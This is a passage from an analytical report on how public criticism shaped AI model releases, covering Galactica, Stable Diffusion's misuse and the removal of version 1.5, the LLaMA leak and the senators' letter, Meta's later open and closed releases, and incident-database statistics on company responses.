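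Ng attributed part of the hostility to distrust of Meta, whose products had contributed to polarization and disinformation. He thought that a lesser-known or more trusted developer would have had more leeway, as Stability AI had when it met little criticism for releasing an image generator with few safeguards. Taylor thought that people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election and that a company with less "reputational baggage" was always going to start the boom in language models. Meta had also drawn bad press that August for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that made offensive and untrue statements. LeCun called the reaction "anti-Meta prejudice", but he was defending his own project. Ng was not, and he also thought it fair to judge a company by its record.

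The two companies also had different amounts to gain by keeping their demos online. According to Taylor, language models were not a priority at Meta in 2022, so the company lost very little by closing a free demo. Language models were OpenAI's main business, and every conversation gave it material for improving them. In the formula p × v × L > B, B was far larger for OpenAI, so it could rationally have tolerated as much anger as Meta faced. LeCun made a similar point in a January 2023 tweet, writing that established companies had "less to gain and more to lose than cash-hungry startups" from releasing flawed demos, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative*.

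The launches differed in all these respects at once, and two cases cannot show how much each one mattered.

### The effect on Meta's next releases

The best evidence that the backlash against Galactica changed a later release comes from LeCun. When Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers three months later, someone asked him why they had to fill out a form. He answered that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". This is direct testimony that backlash led to revision, but it is also a jibe from someone who was still angry and had reason to blame the critics for an unpopular restriction. Pineau gave a calmer account that supports his, telling VentureBeat that Meta had "probably misjudged" expectations, had since learned to publish guides to responsible use, and had applied the lessons to its next generation of models.

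Other claims about Galactica's influence are inferences. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, called it "no coincidence" that Meta had been quiet about generative AI in its products since the bad press for BlenderBot and Galactica. That is plausible, but he cited nobody at Meta who gave this reason. Scialom confirmed that Meta had held back one size of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, mainly because it scored badly on safety, and said he preferred a model that was too safe to one that was not safe enough. He did not connect either remark to Galactica.

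Meta had also been cautious before Galactica. Taylor recalled that its leaders had opposed letting Papers with Code host models because of the legal risk. Any caution Galactica added did not keep the weights of later models restricted for long. In July 2023, eight months after withdrawing the demo, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use.

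## Stable Diffusion, open weights that could not be recalled

Three months before Meta withdrew the Galactica demo, the start-up Stability AI and its partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. People soon used it to make fake pornography of real people, and a member of Congress asked the White House to intervene. Stability AI made later versions harder to misuse, but the early ones stayed in circulation. In 2024, child abusers still used one of them more than any other model to generate abuse images.

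### The release of 22 August 2022

Several organisations built Stable Diffusion. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of the software company Runway and Robin Rombach of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich led the work. Stability AI supplied computing power, and the nonprofit LAION compiled the captioned pictures used to train the model. The partners later disagreed about credit. Björn Ommer, the professor who led the research, told Forbes that Stability AI "jumped on this wagon only later on", as PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reports. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, replied that the company had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator.

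Stability AI first offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but someone leaked them before the company released them to everyone on 22 August. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that allowed commercial use but made ethical and legal use the user's responsibility. The licence forbade unlawful, exploitative and misleading uses, and anyone who passed the model on had to pass on the licence too.

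The software also included a safety filter, a separate program that checked each finished picture and blocked any it classified as objectionable. Stability AI pointed out that users could readily adjust the filter's settings. They could also switch it off, because its code was public and ran on their own computers, and the model worked without it. The model needed just under 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer had.

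OpenAI had been far more restrictive with DALL-E 2, the image generator that inspired Stable Diffusion. When it announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it kept the weights private. It also made users sign up, filtered requests and pictures, and suspended people who kept asking for forbidden content. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three researchers at MIT, knew of no clear case of anyone using it to make particularly offensive pictures. Less than five months after the announcement, people could make comparable pictures with Stable Diffusion without such controls.

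Mostaque had chosen openness on principle. In an interview carried by Taipei Times (2022), he said that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not control such models. Stability AI would make money by charging for special access and selling licences to generate famous characters. People who downloaded the free model therefore had no payments to withhold if they disliked what others did with it.

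### Misuse and a letter to the White House

Reddit soon banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography, under its rule against sharing intimate images without the subject's consent. Casper and colleagues worried most about how easy such images had become to make. Convincing fakes had long been possible with photo-editing software, but they took time and skill. Tools that appeared soon after the release let people who could not write code train the model to reproduce a particular person's appearance from three to five photographs.

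In September 2022, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Her letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, described images of violently beaten Asian women that users had generated and posted in chat rooms, and threads of generated pornography of real people on the message board 4chan. Eshoo thought it "plausible and probable" that people had also made sexual images of children. She conceded that nobody could know how many, because users ran Stable Diffusion privately.

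Eshoo accused Stability AI of taking no discernible steps to prevent misuse that it should have foreseen. She also cited a message in which Mostaque told users who wanted to make offensive pictures to do so on their own hardware once the model was released, and listed suitable hardware. She took this as instructions for misuse. More charitably, Mostaque may have wanted to keep such pictures off Stability AI's hosted service, where they would have embarrassed the company. Either way, the message directed offensive use to users' own hardware, where neither the company nor its critics could see it.

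Eshoo urged the White House to use any powers it had, including export controls, against this and similar releases, and to brief her office on any further powers it might need. The government already used export controls to restrict technical information with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Eshoo compared AI models to nuclear materials, which can produce energy or "horrible atrocities". She supported wider access to AI but did not want companies to profit from careless releases.

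Export controls could not have retrieved Stable Diffusion, because people around the world had already had the file for a month, though they might have deterred the next release. Eshoo had noted reports that Stability AI was seeking capital, and the company soon announced $101 million in funding despite the criticism.

### The case for publishing the weights

Ryan Khurana replied to Eshoo in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that few people want gatekeepers for the whole internet because some websites are malicious. In his view, the law should punish people after they commit crimes with a tool, and should punish the toolmaker only if the toolmaker intended the harm. He also pointed out that the US Constitution protects much offensive speech, and that the same technology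 could help detect illegal pictures. Khurana was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a generative AI company, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome.

Khurana had evidence for the benefits. Within two months, developers had built many new products on Stable Diffusion and recreated many of DALL-E 2's features at much lower cost. His proposal to punish users afterwards is weaker because it depends on finding them, and someone who makes a fake nude at home may leave no trace until it circulates.

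Stability AI (2023) made a broader case for openness in a letter to two senators, arguing that users of a closed model have to trust its developer, while an open model lets outsiders check for faults and lets small companies build competing products. Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reported that 1,417 outside developers had published 2,036 variants of SDXL, a later image model, by February 2024. It also cited an estimate by the online publication Everypixel Journal that Stable Diffusion models were behind up to 80% of all AI-generated pictures. Brooks (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, told a Senate subcommittee that architects used Stable Diffusion to explore designs and that researchers were testing it as a way to study medical disorders.

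Casper and colleagues saw little social benefit in general-purpose image generators beyond entertainment, which seems too harsh given these examples. Their reply to the claim that someone would have released such a model anyway is better. They agreed that generators of offensive pictures were probably inevitable, but argued that a delay would have given lawmakers and safety researchers time to prepare. They also wanted the public to blame others besides the people who make abusive pictures. They thought the sites that distributed the copies shared responsibility, as did OpenAI, because it had shown that such a model was possible and published many details of its method.

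The arguments for openness do not justify including so much sexual material in the first release. Stability AI could have removed it from the training data and still published the weights, as it did three months later.

### Version 1.5 and the limits of one partner's caution

Users had been waiting for weeks for version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion when Runway published it on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, Runway's partner, asked the site to take it down. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c told users that Stability AI had called the upload a leak of its intellectual property. The employee asked both companies to explain themselves in public.

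Runway's chief executive replied in the same thread that there had been no breach. He said that Esser and Rombach had developed the model and that the licence allowed its publication, and he thanked Stability AI on Runway's behalf for its "compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew its request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion.

One user argued that Stability AI could not have won. Version 1.5 was a further-trained copy of an earlier version, and that version's licence gave everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to distribute the model and anything derived from it. No court ruled on this argument. Even a successful takedown would have left version 1.4 in circulation, and anyone who had already downloaded version 1.5 could have posted it elsewhere.

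Stability AI's takedown request concerned ownership, but the company had held back version 1.5 over safety. In a public post that October, Daniel Jeffries of Stability AI explained that regulators and the public had called for more attention to safety. In the Hugging Face thread, one user blamed Eshoo's letter. By the company's own account, then, outside criticism delayed the release, but the delay ended when Runway uploaded the model. Many users thanked Runway for releasing it uncensored, so the upload improved Runway's standing with them.

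When several partners hold the same weights, any one of them can release the weights, so preventing a release requires all of them to hold back. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three partners independently has an 80% chance of deciding against publication. The chance that all three decide against it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The threat of bad publicity therefore has to deter even the least cautious partner, which may be a company with few critics and many eager users.

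Shared development also let the companies avoid blame. AI safety experts David Evan Harris and David Willner asked both companies about version 1.5 and reported the results in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Stability AI emphasized that it had neither released nor maintained the model, and Runway did not reply. Stability AI's statement was accurate, but the company had paid for the computing power to train the model.

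### What changed in versions 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI took over exclusive development in late 2022 and released version 2.0 that November. The company removed sexual images from the training data, a more durable safeguard than the earlier filter. The filter blocked images that the model could still generate, so a user could get them by disabling it. A model trained on few sexual images generates them poorly, and users can't fix that by changing a setting.

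Mostaque said the aim was to prevent child abuse imagery. A model that has learned to draw both children and sexual acts can combine the two, and the developer of an open model cannot stop users from asking it to. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque described the choice as "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW", meaning sexual content.

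Version 2.0 was also worse at imitating living artists. Users had often asked for pictures in the style of Greg Rutkowski, a game artist who had publicly objected to AI imitation, but these requests no longer worked well. Mostaque denied removing artists from the data. He attributed the change to a new text encoder, the component that turns a user's words into numbers that guide the picture. The old encoder, from OpenAI, had learned the names of many artists and celebrities that its replacement, built by LAION, had not.

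In *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) described these changes as a response to criticism of earlier versions, and thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI also wanted to avoid lawsuits over artists and celebrities. The evidence that criticism led to revision is therefore stronger for the sexual images, where Mostaque cited the danger Eshoo had raised. He did not mention her letter, though, and may have reached the same conclusion without it. The loss of artists' styles could have been a response to protest, a legal precaution or a side effect of new software.

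Many users were furious and accused Stability AI of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* predicted that apps built on the old version would not switch to the new one, even though the new one was technically better. Users could refuse the new version because they already had the old one.

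Mostaque told the critics that they could train the model on sexual images themselves. He compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base to which people could add their own toppings. Training an existing model further costs much less than training one from scratch, so although version 2.0 made abuse harder for casual users, determined users could still manage it.

On 7 December Stability AI released version 2.1, which partly reversed the change. The company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that version 2.0's training data filter had mistaken many innocent pictures for adult content and removed so many pictures of people that the model drew people poorly. After users complained, the company made the filter less aggressive and trained version 2.0 further on the larger set of pictures.

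Stability AI had loosened a filter that had removed too much, but the new one still removed adult content. The company said that version 2.1 was better at anatomy, popular culture and a range of art styles, and that many old prompts worked again, but it did not say that it had restored the ability to imitate particular artists. In testimony the following July, Brooks said that Stability AI filtered unsafe images from the training data of every version it had developed alone, a group that did not include version 1.5.

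### Abuse images in the training data

In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, and Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, reported that offenders were using open image models to make child sexual abuse material. The Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM* describes how advances in realistic adult content had carried over to images of children. Some offenders trained the models further on pictures of real victims to create new pictures of the same children.

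Six months later the observatory found that some abuse images had been in the training data from the start. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, examined LAION-5B, the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion, which holds more than 5 billion captions with links to pictures on the web, but not the pictures themselves. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly used software that computes a digital fingerprint of each picture and compares it with those of known abuse images. They did not look at the pictures, but reported matches to child-protection organisations, and a Canadian centre confirmed the matches where possible.

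The investigation identified hundreds of known abuse images and more than 3,000 suspected ones, according to the observatory's summary and a Forbes article in the AI Incident Database. Together they made up less than one in a million of the dataset's entries. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) nonetheless describes version 1.5 as unusually dangerous, both because it was trained on some abuse images and because it was trained on sexual images of adults alongside ordinary pictures of children. The combination of adult sexual images and pictures of children probably matters more to what the model can generate, since the abuse images were so rare. Mostaque had refused to allow that combination in version 2.0. Training on the abuse images was also a separate harm, because developers used records of real children's abuse to build a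 product.

This finding partly supports Stability AI's argument for openness. Thiel could check LAION-5B because anyone could download it, while outsiders cannot check a dataset that a company keeps secret. But his findings came 16 months after Stable Diffusion's first release. LAION immediately took the dataset offline, and in August 2024 it published a new version with more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images removed, but neither step changed the models already trained on the original.

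### The removal of version 1.5

Thiel wanted the older model to disappear as well. He told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", particularly versions that lacked safeguards and were often used for abuse. Hugging Face went on offering version 1.5 for another eight months. According to IEEE Spectrum, people downloaded it from the site more than 6 million times in August 2024, making it the most popular image generator there. Many downloads may have been repeats, but even if only 1% were new copies, that would be 60,000 that month.

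Runway deleted version 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Harris and Willner had been asking the companies why it was still available, and in IEEE Spectrum they called the deletion a triumph that came "seemingly in response to our questions". Runway called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

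The timing supports Harris and Willner's account, because the model had been online for 22 months and Runway deleted it days after Harris contacted the company. But that week French police had arrested Pavel Durov, the chief executive of the messaging app Telegram, in an investigation partly about child abuse material. San Francisco's city attorney had also just sued a group of websites that made fake nudes. Runway may have feared prosecution or a lawsuit as much as bad publicity, and it lost little by deleting an old model that it gave away.

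After the deletion removed its best-known source, version 1.5 was still available on Civitai, another hosting site, along with hundreds of models derived from it. That April, Civitai had signed child-safety principles that, according to IEEE Spectrum, require sites to remove models known to have been trained on abuse images. But its spokesperson said the company did not know what data version 1.5 had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.

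Users also put version 1.5 back on Hugging Face. One uploader labelled a copy a mirror of the deleted page (Hugging Face, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*), and another described theirs as an archival re-upload (Hugging Face, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*). Users responded similarly after Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users moved thousands of models of real people to Hugging Face, and some shared software for uploading them in batches.

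In November 2024, three months after the deletion, Thorn still described version 1.5 as the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to the sexual abuse of children. They mostly used variants further trained on adult pornography, and some had added training on abuse images. Photorealistic AI pictures made up only about 1% of the abuse files in the online communities that Thorn sampled, but the share of AI-generated abuse images that looked like photographs rose from about 66% in June 2023 to 82.8% in a later sample. Thorn warns that investigators searching for children in danger now have more trouble telling which pictures show a real child.

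Offenders may have moved to newer models since Thorn's assessment, but they did not need to, because their copies of version 1.5 still work. Criticism probably helped persuade Stability AI to remove sexual images from version 2.0, and it may have persuaded Runway to delete a web page, but neither decision affected the copies of version 1.5 that people already had.

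## The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter to Meta

In February 2023 Meta released a language model called LLaMA, intending to share it only with researchers. The weights leaked a week later, and in June two US senators accused Meta of carelessness but imposed no penalty. Six weeks after their letter, Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, for research and commercial use.

### A gate that lasted a week

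Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). It was powerful for its size. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tests and Google's PaLM on all but two, although the largest PaLM had 540 billion parameters.

Anyone who wanted LLaMA's weights had to apply. Meta considered applications from academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society case by case, and its licence forbade commercial use. Meta hoped that outsiders would study faults such as bias and false statements, and it restricted access to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. If Meta had kept the weights on its own servers and only let researchers query the model, they could not have examined its internals or retrained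 it as they liked.

The plan relied on every recipient to keep the weights private. Suppose, with invented figures, that Meta approved 1,000 people and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them. The chance that at least one would leak them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

On Friday 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to LLaMA on 4chan. BitTorrent lets people copy pieces of a file directly from one another's computers, so no single website could delete the file. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* mentions that someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own GitHub page.

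Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process but that the release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices.

At the same time, Meta tried to have copies removed from GitHub and Hugging Face. In a copyright notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) alleged that a project called llama-dl, and most of the copies other users had made of it, infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to llama-dl and all its copies, 403 projects in total. Meta's legal argument concerned ownership, not safety, as had Stability AI's in its complaint about version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. The notices made the weights harder to find on well-known sites, but people could still share them over BitTorrent and keep the copies they already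 had.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, because most of the public still had no easy access to LLaMA but it was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Researchers who respected the licence still had to apply for access, while people who ignored it could get the model without applying.

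### What people did with LLaMA

Much of the early work was useful or harmless. Mondaq reported that programmers adapted the largest model to run on a single data-centre chip and the 13-billion-parameter version to run on a laptop. The AI researcher Shawn Presser posted examples of LLaMA imitating Star Trek characters.

Stanford researchers built Alpaca, a chatbot based on LLaMA, and a version of it could run on a phone. VentureBeat reports that Meta had given Stanford access to LLaMA under its research licence, although people often attribute Alpaca to the leak. Alpaca is therefore evidence for the value of sharing weights with researchers, which Meta already intended to do.

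The evidence of harm was thinner. Some people used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, which deceives the other person but is much less serious than the uses critics feared. According to CyberScoop, LLaMA could easily produce spam and disinformation, and someone with technical skill could train it further to help with malware or explosives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried less about LLaMA itself than about the growing number of such models. Because nobody fully knew what these models could do, he thought each new one raised the chance that somebody would find a dangerous ability in a model that was already widely available. Clark had an interest in this argument, since Anthropic competed with Meta and kept its own weights private.

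The short list of known abuses may also partly reflect how little anyone could see, because people ran LLaMA on their own computers.

### The charge against Meta

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Hawley's office published the full text of the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

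The senators agreed that publishing a model lets more people find and fix its faults, and that keeping AI in a few companies' hands could stifle competition. But they complained that Meta had sent a powerful model to many people with little protection, should have known it would spread, and "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment". They noted that LLaMA's research paper and model card (a short document describing a model and its limits) reported measurements of bias but did not discuss what would happen if the public got the weights.

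This was an inference from what Meta had published. Meta might have assessed the risk privately and decided to accept it, in which case it could have answered the charge by publishing the assessment.

Blumenthal and Hawley also compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. LLaMA wrote a note pretending to be someone's son and begging for money, a request ChatGPT refused. LLaMA also produced answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The senators acknowledged that criminals had also misused ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud, but argued that a company running a model centrally can update it when it discovers abuse.

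The comparison of LLaMA's refusals with ChatGPT's is weaker than it looks, because ChatGPT was a finished consumer product, while LLaMA, like Galactica, was a base model for researchers and had not been trained to refuse requests. Meta could have added that training, but anyone with the weights could have removed it. The argument about central control is stronger, because Meta could not have corrected or withdrawn the leaked copies, however it had trained the model.

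The letter ended with nine questions, which the senators wanted answered by 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, whether it had considered the risk of a leak, and whom it had consulted. They asked what Meta had done since the leak to track misuse and whether it had changed its policies. They also asked whether it had considered offering access through an API or on Meta's own computers, and whether it had rules about when a model was too capable to release. The last two questions were about Meta's use of its customers' personal data.

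### Whether Meta answered

Meta is not known to have replied publicly to these questions, though it may have replied privately. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told staff at a company meeting that week that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research". Blumenthal brought up the letter at a hearing on 25 July but did not mention an answer, according to *Senate Hearing 118-108*.

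The public did not learn how many people had received the weights or whether anyone at Meta had considered that they might leak. The senators had asked Meta for this information but had not ordered it to answer. They could have followed up with hearings or legislation, but in June 2023 Congress was still considering what an AI law might contain.

### The objection from open-source developers

Several researchers and developers told VentureBeat that the letter threatened useful work. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called it a "nasty gram", a message that regulates nothing but implies an "or else". He expected lawmakers to restrict open models by putting similar pressure on the companies that host them, without passing a law that anyone could debate or challenge.

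Others suspected that OpenAI or its partner Microsoft would benefit. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, compared the episode to Microsoft's hostility to the free operating system Linux in the 1990s. Neither offered evidence of coordination, and the letter praised open-source competition, which fits badly with the theory.

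Christopher Manning, who directed the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation. But he said it was smaller and less capable than the best private models and not dramatically larger than models that volunteers had already published. A research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had since released a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning and Falcon considered better. Manning therefore thought that LLaMA's release had made little difference and that governments should often regulate how people use a technology instead of whether they can get it.

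Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open copy of LLaMA's training data, drew on his experience fighting spam to argue that spammers would not bother with language models because they had much cheaper ways to write their messages. He also pointed out that people write malicious programs in ordinary programming languages, which nobody proposes to restrict.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, unexpectedly supported Manning's assessment of the risk. At the July hearing, he told the senators that larger open models were heading down "a very dangerous path", but that the risks from those released so far were "relatively limited". If he was right, the senators had picked a weak example of a problem that could become serious. Their questions about risk assessment were still reasonable, because a company that doesn't consider the effects of a leak when its model is harmless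 may not do so when the model is dangerous.

Thierer's prediction is harder to judge. The letter did not deter Meta from releasing open models, but a university or small company with fewer lawyers might have been easier to intimidate. Such a group probably would not have announced a cancelled release.

### Llama 2 as a test of the letter

Meta released Llama 2 in July, with the weights free for research and commercial use. It named Microsoft as its preferred partner and also distributed the model through Amazon and Hugging Face (Meta, 2023). The announcement discussed safety at much greater length than LLaMA's documents had, by the senators' account, and Meta moved in the senators' direction on some of the points they had raised.

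| What the senators asked about | What Meta announced with Llama 2 |
|---|---|
| Testing for abuse | Staff and outside testers tried to provoke harmful answers |
| Training against harmful answers | Meta used such prompts to train the chat versions further |
| Documentation like OpenAI's for GPT-4 | The research paper described the methods, known faults and attempted remedies |
| Preventing abuse after release | A guide for developers and a policy forbidding certain uses |
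| Access through an API in place of the weights | Weights that people could download |
| Rules for when a model is too capable to release | Nothing |

The safety changes left an obvious gap. Meta described tests of the versions it had trained for conversation, but it also published the base versions, so a user could get a model without safety training without having to remove any.

If the letter is judged by the release decision, it failed. LLaMA had been available only by application and only for research, while its successor was also available to businesses. Meta had probably planned this before the senators wrote. The week of the letter, Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview that LLaMA would power AI agents for small businesses, and a week later the news site The Information reported that Meta was preparing a commercial version, according to VentureBeat.

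At the hearing, a week after the launch, Blumenthal said that the second version had more documentation of its safety work, but that business decisions seemed to be driving Meta's agenda. His description is accurate, but the letter did not necessarily produce the documentation. The six weeks between the letter and the launch were a short time to commission outside tests, train a model on the results and write everything up. Joelle Pineau traced Meta's guides to responsible use to the Galactica episode. Businesses considering a commercial model would also have wanted to read about its faults. The letter may have made the safety section longer or more prominent, but Meta had enough other reasons to write one.

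Openness also drew a lot of praise. Meta reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA and said a broad group of companies, cloud providers, academics and policy experts supported its approach. The Decoder saw the endorsements that accompanied the launch as a hedge on Meta's open-source bet, which suggests the company expected criticism and wanted respected people on its side. Clark had said in March that Meta was using open access to distinguish itself from its competitors.

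The commercial explanation has the most evidence. Meta wanted businesses to build on its model, and admirers of openness made that plan easier to defend. The leak may also have contributed by showing how little the application process protected. If determined wrongdoers would get the weights anyway, Meta gave up less by dropping that process. This last point is an inference, since Meta's announcement did not give it as a reason.

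The case also shows that a developer can lose little business over a completely visible failure. It was public knowledge that LLaMA had leaked and that it was Meta's model, so v in the formula p × v × L > B was close to 1. But L, the lost business, was small. Meta earned most of its money from advertisers, who had no obvious reason to leave over a research model, and the people who downloaded LLaMA were mostly pleased to have it. B, the gain from releasing, included the chance to make Meta's models a standard that other companies built on.

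### Meta's release policy since Llama 2

Meta kept publishing weights, including those of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 2024. By 2025 its main difficulty was keeping up with its rivals. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), the Llama models had received a middling response from users and in independent rankings. In 2025 Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

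Meta released the group's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept its weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's open-source strategy and linked the model to a multibillion-dollar effort to keep pace with competitors. Meta's shares jumped 6% that day, although investors may have liked the model itself and not cared whether it was open. Meta was considering selling access to selected partners and hoped to open later versions, according to Quartz (2026).

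This closure should not count as a late success for the senators. It came almost three years after their letter and after several open releases, and it coincided with an expensive attempt to catch up with companies that sell access to private models. Nolan (2026) points out in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that those companies had earned more from their models than Meta had from Llama.

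Meta partly reversed the policy within months. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open-weight models that can run on a laptop, and announced that it would also open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In a 6,500-word essay explaining the decision, Zuckerberg argued that a few companies, governments or other institutions should not control advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). He also wanted American open models to beat Chinese ones and asked the US government to remove obstacles to that. Nolan suggested more commercial motives, since Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness offered a way to stand out, regain momentum and reassure investors.

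The return to openness had limits. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would publish the weights. Meta also launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wanted to keep private. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang referred to security and performance. "Security" could mean preventing misuse, protecting Meta's technology or both, and neither is the same as fear of public criticism.

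By the end of October, Meta was publishing some strong models and keeping its best one to itself. This lets it gain goodwill and outside improvements from open weights while keeping a model that competitors cannot copy. It may also be safer than publishing everything, whatever Meta's motive.

Meta published the promised weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta wrote that it had given the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks. It said it had also tested the model for the most severe dangers and found that the model met the release thresholds in its own safety framework.

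The senators had asked in 2023 whether Meta had a policy of this kind. Their letter is probably not the main reason Meta now has one, since California's SB 53 covers such frameworks and other AI companies publish them too. Meta posted detailed results in a model card but said the full evaluation report would come later, by which time anyone who wanted the weights could already have them.

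## How often public failures change what developers offer

The cases of Galactica, Stable Diffusion and LLaMA are well documented because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how companies normally respond to a failure. Several groups of researchers have tallied the outcomes of hundreds of other AI incidents. In most of the recorded cases, the company did not change its product. Companies mainly warn their investors about harms that could cost the company money.

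### What followed recorded incidents

For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents to study failures of chatbots and similar text-based products. The incidents came mainly from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports. The researchers, who work at Giskard, a company that sells tests for AI systems, asked how each failure had harmed the deployer, the organisation that offered the chatbot to the public. Damage to reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of the incidents they analysed, legal liability in about 10%, and financial loss in only two cases.

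Yet 69% of the incidents led to no change in the product. Deployers patched the product after 19% of them and shut it down after 12%. These percentages probably describe the 68 incidents for which the researchers could document the conversation, rather than all 700, because they match 47, 13 and 8 cases out of 68.

The figure of almost 90% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes many incidents that were embarrassing but lost no one a customer. Le Jeune and colleagues classified each incident by its most serious kind of harm and graded severity separately. Their lowest grade includes failures that had no immediate effect on the deployer's business or reputation. About a fifth of the incidents in the reputation category had severe consequences, but the researchers counted a forced shutdown as one sign of severity, so that fraction is not evidence that severe damage causes shutdowns.

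The company that deploys a chatbot is also often not the one that developed the underlying model. The chatbots that went offline included one at a Chevrolet dealership in California and one at DPD, a parcel company. When a car dealer takes down its chatbot, the developer can keep selling the model to other customers.

A larger count covers many kinds of AI, including driver assistance and facial recognition. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify what happened after 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, another public database built mostly from news stories. An incident could have several outcomes.

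| What followed the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company or another responsible party made a statement | 541 | 51% |
| Someone investigated | 357 | 34% |
| Someone began legal action | 176 | 17% |
| The company removed content or recalled a product | 121 | 11% |
| Someone punished those responsible | 114 | 11% |
| The company changed the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| The public protested | 95 | 9% |
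| A government or company changed a law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Victims received compensation | 65 | 6% |
| The company discontinued a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

Removals, design changes and discontinuations add up to 280, so at most 26% of the incidents changed what a company offered, and fewer if some incidents had more than one of these outcomes. That is close to the 31% in *RealHarm*, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because both counts depend on what journalists reported.

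AI companies made statements in 489 of the incidents, more than four times as often as they changed a design. The statements included denials and justifications as well as apologies. Governments were involved in 101 of the 114 cases of punishment. In one exception, the German magazine Die Aktuelle fired its editor-in-chief after publishing a fake AI-generated interview.

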